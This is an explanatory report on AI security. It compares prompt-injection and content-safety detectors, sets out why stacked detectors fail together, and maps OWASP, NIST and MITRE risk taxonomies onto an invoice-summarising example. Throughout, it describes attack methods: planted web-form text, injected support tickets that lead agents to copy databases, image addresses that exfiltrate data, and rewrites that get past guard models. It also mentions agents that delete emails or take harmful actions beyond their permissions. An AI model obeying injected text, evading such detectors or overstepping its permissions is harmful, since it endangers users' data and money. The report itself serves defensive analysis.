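A content classifier examines meaning, but it often misses malicious instructions because a request to forward some files, for example, is not hateful, violent or obscene. *WAInjectBench* (2025) includes an attack on web agents that contains no explicit command. The planted text is "This is the right place to input the address", which would be ordinary on any web form.

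Waibl and colleagues compared 33 detection systems. They asked general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether texts were harmful. On two sets of prompt injections, the best of these models caught 69.2%. Two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, caught 92.1% and 95.6%, but Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless texts, compared with 0.3% for PIGuard. Waibl and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models might narrow the gap if asked about injections instead of harm.

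Results for specialised content classifiers are worse. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught only 8.4% of the injections in the HackaPrompt set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a high rate of false alarms when Google used ShieldGemma, a content-safety model, to look for injections. This was probably because the harmless examples were spam emails, which resemble the material ShieldGemma had learned to flag. The paper recommends training a detector on prompt injection alone.

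Injection detectors fail in the opposite way when used to find harmful content, because they tend to react to how a text looks. When Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of the harmful requests and 81.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. An alarm from it is therefore weak evidence that a request is harmful, though it might still satisfy an operator who wants to block every disguised request.

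Addagada reports even higher false-alarm rates for Meta's Prompt Guard 2, 96% on harmless requests to agents and 98% on a set of chat messages. These figures deserve caution because Addagada was presenting a competing product. Waibl and colleagues, who sell no detector, found an average false-alarm rate above 25% for the same model, and the average was that high only because of one unusual set of test prompts.

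One model can learn to handle both kinds of threat, but Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that a single guard model struggles to cover everything, because an agent that deletes emails without permission may not fit any usual category of harmful content. They assembled 32,460 conversations covering 15 kinds of violation, from hate speech to agents breaking their rules, and propose sending each conversation to one or more of five specialist guardrails.

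The figures support specialists only weakly. Training on the new data raised Llama Guard 3's accuracy in classifying conversations as safe or unsafe from 70.0% to 88.2%. The best version with specialists reached 89.2%, but so did a single trained model of another make. Specialists had a clearer lead, of about two percentage points, on conversations from sources outside the training data. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model the additional question.

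Content classifiers need continued training as attacks change, and the form of a text can affect whether they catch it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six kinds of threat that got past a guard model which the security company Sangfor used from April to June 2026. Three used unfamiliar forms, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three concerned subjects the model had not learned to flag, such as help with gambling.

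### Why a second detector may add little

If one detector is not enough, an operator can add another. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for the share that both miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%.

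Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such pairs of detectors on 560 agent actions that a safety system should block, such as deleting a live database. Some of the detectors were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 text patterns.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
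| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught about half of the actions the first judge missed; it would have caught nine-tenths if their mistakes had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On its own, the pattern list was slightly less accurate than a judge, but adding it to a judge helped much more than adding a second judge, because the list and the judge failed on different actions.

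Improving one detector does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, it missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but it caught no more of the actions that groups of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but still caught a few that the judges had missed.

The results also depend on what happens to uncertain cases. One judge often referred an action to a person instead of blocking it. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, as they do in the table, but 9.8% if nobody is there to receive them.

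Independence in these tests does not guarantee independence elsewhere. The pattern list missed 52.9% of a set of actions involving cloud services and other subjects its rules did not target. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the detectors, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

Detectors often fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. The best guard model in Young's test was right on 91.0% of prompts from public test sets but only 33.8% of new ones, and the other nine also did much worse on new prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found that no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those from two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from the difficulty of each request rather than similarities between safeguards.

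False alarms also accumulate when safeguards are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

### One invoice, four harmful outputs

Suppose an assistant summarises a $500 invoice on a web page for a clerk. The summary might contain a script, an image address that carries confidential data to an attacker's server, a false total of $50, or a fraudster's phone number in place of the supplier's. The table shows how five controls would handle each of these, judging by how each control works.

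The number-only field accepts only amounts from $0.00 to $9,999.99. The source check compares factual claims with the visible invoice and the company's supplier records. The content classifier resembles OpenAI's moderation service, which, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), scores text in 13 categories such as harassment, violence and illicit activity.

| Output | Encoding | Address allowlist | Number-only field | Source check | Content classifier |
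|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Stops it | Limits where it can send data | Stops it | Misses it, as it makes no claim | Probably misses it |
| Image address carrying data | Stops it if the page shows addresses as plain text | Stops it unless an approved site forwards data | Stops it | Misses it, as it makes no claim | Misses it |
| False total of $50 | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Catches it | Misses it |
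| Fraudster's phone number | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it | Catches it if the records hold the real number | Probably misses it |

Encoding and the allowlist affect only the first two outputs, as the rule predicts for defences that act on a text's form or destination. The number-only field stops everything except the false total. It is narrow enough to limit what the assistant can mean as well as which characters it can use. It rejects a ten-digit phone number as too large to be a valid amount, but it accepts both $50 and $500, whichever is the true total.

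How much the field can hold still matters if its contents are sent somewhere else. It allows a million different amounts, enough to hold any six-digit login code. A code disguised as an amount would look like a strange total on the clerk's screen, but an automatic reply containing that amount would leak the code to the supplier.

The number-only field and the source check together stop all four outputs, but the clerk gets no written summary. If the clerk needs one, the office can encode the text, load no outside images, and check both the total and the phone number against its records. A second content classifier would not help with the false total, because neither classifier would flag "$50".

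## How current risk lists mix the two kinds of threat

A company choosing controls for its assistant often starts from a published list of risks, such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP's documents have no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. If one entry covers two kinds of threat, a supplier can honestly report that it has addressed the entry after protecting against only one.

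### Output handling and misinformation in three editions

Each edition of the OWASP list has one entry for outputs that software handles unsafely and another for outputs that are wrong.

| Edition | Unsafe handling | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Insecure Output Handling, 2nd | Overreliance, 9th |
| 2025 | Improper Output Handling, 5th | Misinformation, 9th |
| 2026 | Improper Output Handling, 10th | Misinformation, 7th |

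The change from "Overreliance" to "Misinformation" replaced a mistake by the reader with a fault in the output. OWASP did not make this change throughout the 2025 edition. The entry on output handling still contrasts that risk with "Overreliance", which was no longer a category. It says output handling concerns the checks on an output before it reaches another component, while overreliance concerns trusting an output's accuracy too much. This is close to the line between exploit-level and meaning-level threats, but two of the entry's own examples cross it.

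One example is an application that puts a model's text into an email template without escaping it, "potentially leading to phishing attacks". Escaping would stop injected code from adding a fake login form or disguising a link, but it wouldn't stop a plain sentence asking customers to phone a fraudster, which can deceive people as the forged Emulex release did.

The other example is the invented package, a code library that a model recommends but that does not exist. A Japanese translation of the misinformation entry, *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, also lists this risk, so two companies could log the same incident under different entries. Encoding is a main control for output handling, but it does not help here because an invented name needs no special characters.

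The third edition of OWASP's list came out on 3 August 2026. Respan summarises its Improper Output Handling entry as covering unsafe use of an output, and its Misinformation entry as covering output that is wrong. These descriptions overlap because people and programs can use a wrong output unsafely. OWASP also added insecure code from coding assistants to the output-handling entry, but such code can also be wrong in the ordinary sense, as when a programmer asks for a secure login page and gets one with a vulnerability. OWASP extended existing entries because it thought thin new ones would splinter the list.

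The new definition of misinformation is clearer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The receiver can therefore be a person, conventional software or another model, but in each case the harm comes from the content. Libicki's lending program, which relaxed its rules after a flood of fabricated requests, would fit this definition if a model had written the requests.

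Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the output handling entry has also expanded to cover terminals that execute control codes and programs that automatically fetch addresses in a model's output. Both additions are exploit-level threats, and together they cover the terminal DNS leak and EchoLeak.

### What the 2026 ranking can show

Earlier editions relied only on a vote of practitioners. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using automatic classifiers, it found that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgment.

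Misinformation had the widest gap between the two measures, finishing close to last in the vote but close to first in the incident record. It rose from ninth to seventh overall. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Output handling fell further than any other entry, even though its scope had grown.

The weights are not enough to reconstruct the ranking. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each entry's positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the record, so its average would have been at least

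0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti describes it as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. If OWASP had averaged each entry's positions in the two rankings, it would have scored about 2 and finished ahead of prompt injection. OWASP presumably combined something other than positions, such as the number of votes each entry received. The final order also doesn't show how far apart the entries are, so output handling, in tenth place, could be just behind the fifth entry or far behind it.

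Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". That is plausible, but a ranking cannot confirm it. All five entries below output handling in 2025 passed it in 2026, which would also have happened if those five risks had stayed constant while output handling became less dangerous.

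OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good defences, saying that security teams "fight injection hard", so few clean cases reach a public database. The way incidents are sorted could also produce a low count. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and ended with a data leak. If the classifiers gave such an incident only one label and chose "sensitive information disclosure", the count for prompt injection would be one lower even though no defence had stopped the attack. Labelling each incident by both cause and effect and then recounting would show how much of the gap comes from the sorting.

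Misinformation may be easier to record than data theft, because a user can notice a wrong answer and report it, while an attacker stealing data tries to avoid detection. The counts also depend on which databases are included, since a collection of AI harms is likely to contain more false answers than a register of software flaws. Counting incidents also gives a wrong answer about opening hours the same weight as the loss of a customer database.

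The gap between the vote and the incident record is still informative because, in Patel's view, the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Security teams may have ranked misinformation low partly because a wrong invoice total is usually someone else's responsibility. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describing the new method as "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents". But the incidents carried only a quarter of the weight, so they could adjust the vote but could hardly overturn it.

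Anyone who cites the list also has to give the year. LLM05 meant output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in 2026, so a supplier's statement that its product "covers LLM05" could refer to either.

### OWASP's separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published another top ten list, this one for agents. Invicti distinguishes the lists by whether the model is a component of an application or acts, with its own tools and memory. The boundary is not firm, because a false total that leads an agent to make a wrong payment fits the 2026 definition of misinformation but also involves an agent acting. OWASP advises reading both lists.

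*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, includes two entries that match the exploit and meaning levels well. Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) covers cases in which ordinary language leads an agent to run an attacker's code, so the receiver is an interpreter. In Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the receiver is a person, misled by a confident, polished explanation into approving a harmful action.

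Listing the two kinds of threat separately helps with incidents that involve both. In the approval-prompt attack that Checkmarx described, the agent's description of a command persuades the user to approve it, and the shell then runs it. A defender who reads an entry for each threat has reason to consider both a clearer approval prompt and a sandbox. A single entry on "unsafe agent output" would make it easier to stop after finding one of these defenses.

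OWASP sorted only one of the remaining entries by receiver, the one on insecure messages between agents. Agent Goal Hijack and Rogue Agents describe why an agent misbehaves. Identity and Privilege Abuse concerns the agent's powers, and Cascading Failures concerns how an error spreads. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack, which accounts for the injected email but not for the image that carried the data out.

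### Taxonomies from NIST, MITRE and academic researchers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two documents that divide the subject differently. One, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does, extracting private information or getting around restrictions on its use. This scheme would class both a hijacked tool call and a falsified invoice total as violations of the system's integrity, although they need different controls.

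NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks, including both accidents and attacks. It has a separate category for "confabulation", its term for false statements that a model makes confidently. Its information-security category is more mixed, covering both attacks on AI systems and the help that AI systems can give hackers. That category could include a script in a summary that attacks a browser as well as a phishing letter that a chatbot writes for a criminal to deceive its reader.

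MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the methods that attackers use against AI systems, grouped by goal. It comes closer to classifying individual steps. One entry describes leaking data through the way a program displays a model's answer, for example by loading an image. Another describes publishing something, such as a software package, under a name that a model has invented. But ATLAS covers only attacks, so it leaves out accidental errors, such as an assistant misreading £14,000 as £41,000.

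*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) groups 21 risks into six areas, including misinformation, malicious uses and discrimination. None of the six is about output that attacks the software receiving it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), an early security study of indirect prompt injection, classifies how an attacker delivers an instruction separately from the harm it does, such as fraud, intrusion or manipulated content. An attack can therefore have one label for its delivery and another for its effect.

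Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions work similarly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead sort risks by the underlying failure, such as lost provenance. This helps engineers find the fault, but the same failure can allow either a hijacked payment or a false summary.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

*Jailbreaking* usually means wording a request so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Risk lists differ on whether this counts as prompt injection.

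OWASP's 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is broad enough to include jailbreaking too, because it covers any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. ATLAS lists the two separately but describes a jailbreak as the result of a prompt injection crafted to remove the model's restrictions.

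Vassilev and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from indirect prompt injection by who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the system's main user attacks it directly to get around limits on the output, while indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls something the model reads. NIST's other document discusses jailbreaking under dangerous and hateful content, and prompt injection under information security.

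In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), Willison proposed distinguishing the two attacks by how the application works. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training and needs no such application.

| Source | A user talks a chatbot into giving poison instructions | A web page makes an agent forward invoices |
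|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Prompt injection, of the jailbreaking kind | Prompt injection |
| ATLAS | Jailbreak, reached by prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
| Willison | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |

The poison instructions are a meaning-level threat, and the forwarded invoices are an exploit-level one. Willison and NIST separate these two cases, but OWASP's definition covers both.

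Even Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking does not match the distinction between exploit-level and meaning-level threats. A prompt injection that changes a $500 total to $50 has a meaning-level effect, because a clerk ends up believing a false figure. Injection and jailbreaking can also overlap. A web page could contain text that first removes an agent's restrictions and then gives it an instruction, which would be both a jailbreak and an injection.

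The definition of "prompt injection" affects how people read test results. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded roughly 75 times as often with indirect attempts as with direct ones. A buyer who saw one combined rate would not know whether it mostly reflected attacks by the product's own users or attacks in emails from strangers.

### Cause, effect and two ambiguous words

Much of the overlap within OWASP's list arises because some entries are causes, such as Prompt Injection, and others are effects, such as Sensitive Information Disclosure. Excessive Agency is neither, because it concerns the powers that an operator has given the model. Respan describes it as letting damaging actions happen "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave".

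EchoLeak fits all three entries, and it also fits the 2026 version of Improper Output Handling because the browser fetched an image automatically. Someone investigating the attack can work with four labels, since each points to a different possible repair, but they are a problem for someone counting incidents or for a manager who hears that the company has "fixed prompt injection" when engineers have only blocked the image.

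A single entry can also mix causes and effects. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes one of the 2026 examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. The user's model then acts with its own higher privileges and copies out code or whole databases. The planted text is the cause, the privileges make it dangerous, and the leak is the effect. A reader looking for advice could reasonably start with any of the three.

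People create a different confusion when they use "content" to mean the opposite of "exploit". The spreadsheet version of the terminal DNS attack is "content-only" by Chang and colleagues' definition, yet it leaks data through the terminal. A security team that left "content" problems to its moderators would miss the attack, because moderators look for hateful or false statements and would find neither.

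"Output filtering" has at least two meanings, encoding and content classification. OWASP uses the term loosely in its 2025 entry, where a summarising tool sends stolen data to an attacker "without any output validation or filtering". The missing filter could be an address allowlist, an encoder or a classifier trained to recognise confidential data.

Suppose a questionnaire asks suppliers whether they filter their model's output. A supplier with a hate-speech classifier and a supplier with an encoder can both answer yes. Only the encoder reliably stops a script from running, and neither product would catch the false $50 total. The buyer would learn more by asking what the filter examines, what it does when it finds a problem, and which receiver it protects.

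The name of a category can also suggest a control that does not work. The 2025 list had an entry called System Prompt Leakage, which refers to the prompt that contains an application's standing instructions to its model. rharang, in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, called it "a decent discussion under confusing name", because the danger is that developers believe these prompts are secret and put sensitive material in them. OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure in 2026 and tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the prompt.

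### Whether merged categories help a defender

A good argument for keeping false statements and harmful actions together is that one can lead to the other. In a passage of its 2026 list quoted by Invicti, OWASP warns that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when people or software rely on what a model writes. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. An assistant with permission to change live systems could try to fix the nonexistent flaw and break something. If a company leaves false statements to an editorial team and actions to a security team, neither may feel responsible for false statements that lead to harmful actions.

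A merged category is useful to a defender if it indicates which control to use. OWASP's misinformation category does this well. OWASP recommends basing outputs on current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them. In the accounts office, comparing the total with the invoice protects a clerk and a payment program equally. Although the category combines different receivers, the same check works because the threat is at the meaning level in each case.

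Excessive Agency also does well, although it covers both levels. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, summarises the controls that Wilson favours. They include read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, and human approval for anything that is hard to reverse. A read-only tool cannot delete a record, whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has made a mistake. (Constantin notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company.)

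Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disagrees with this approach. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may suit an agent that repairs software and whose changes can be undone. It is much less convincing for an agent that can pay invoices, because the first failure may lose the company money before anyone detects it.

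The Prompt Injection category is less useful when it includes jailbreaking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's main advice is to assume that injected instructions will eventually get through, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. This is the right place to start for an agent that reads web pages. But a jailbroken chatbot that tells someone how to poison a person may have no tools to restrict. A developer who has followed the advice on permissions could think the work is finished when the chatbot still needs refusal training and a content classifier.

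Improper Output Handling also mixes the two kinds of threat, since its examples include phishing and invented packages. Its main controls, encoding and parameterised queries, have no effect on either, so including them makes the controls look weaker and the coverage wider than they really are.

This mixing also affects research that uses the list to measure defences. For example, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) attributes coverage of the OWASP entries to particular defences. A score for a mixed entry depends on which cases the tester chose. If nine of ten tests for output handling contain scripts and one contains a phishing message, an encoder could score 90% while providing no protection against phishing.

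### Six entries sorted by receiver and level

The table below re-sorts six OWASP entries, four from the 2026 list and two from the list for agents. Where an entry covers cases that need different controls, each case has its own row.

| Entry | Case | Receiver | Level | Control to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | A web page makes an agent forward invoices | Language model | Exploit | Limit what the agent can do after reading outside text |
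| Prompt Injection | A user talks a chatbot into giving poison instructions | Person | Meaning | Refusal training and a content classifier |
| Excessive Agency | An assistant that only needs to read email can also send it | Any | Either | Least privilege |
| Misinformation | A summary gives a $500 total as $50 | Person, software or language model | Meaning | Source check |
| Improper Output Handling | A summary contains a script or a terminal control code | Browser or terminal | Exploit | Output encoding |
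| Improper Output Handling | A plain-text email asks customers to phone a fraudster | Person | Meaning | Check the number against company records |
| Improper Output Handling | A coding assistant recommends an invented package | Person, then the computer that installs it | Meaning, then exploit | List of approved packages |
| Unexpected Code Execution | An agent passes an attacker's command to the shell | Command shell | Exploit | Sandbox |
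| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A false explanation persuades a user to approve a command | Person | Meaning | Separate check that does not see the explanation |

Excessive Agency does not fit the columns because it describes a missing limit rather than an output. It could go in a separate list of missing limits, along with the lack of spending caps. The row for the invented package needs two levels because the developer has to believe the recommendation before the computer can run the code.

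The insecure code that OWASP added in 2026 is harder to classify. Suppose a coding assistant writes a login page that accepts any password. The code is harmless when it is displayed as text or described in prose, so it is an exploit-level threat by both tests. Yet no attacker influenced the model, and encoding cannot help because the company wants the code to run. Somebody has to review and test the code, just as somebody has to check a report for false statements. The level identifies how the harm happens, but here a defender also has to know that the output is a program.

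Sorting this way turns six entries into nine rows, and sorting both lists in full would make them much longer. OWASP had reason to worry about splitting its list into too many entries, since people remember a top ten more easily than a top thirty. It could keep its current headings and label each example under them with its receiver and level. A supplier answering a questionnaire would then have to say which examples its controls cover.
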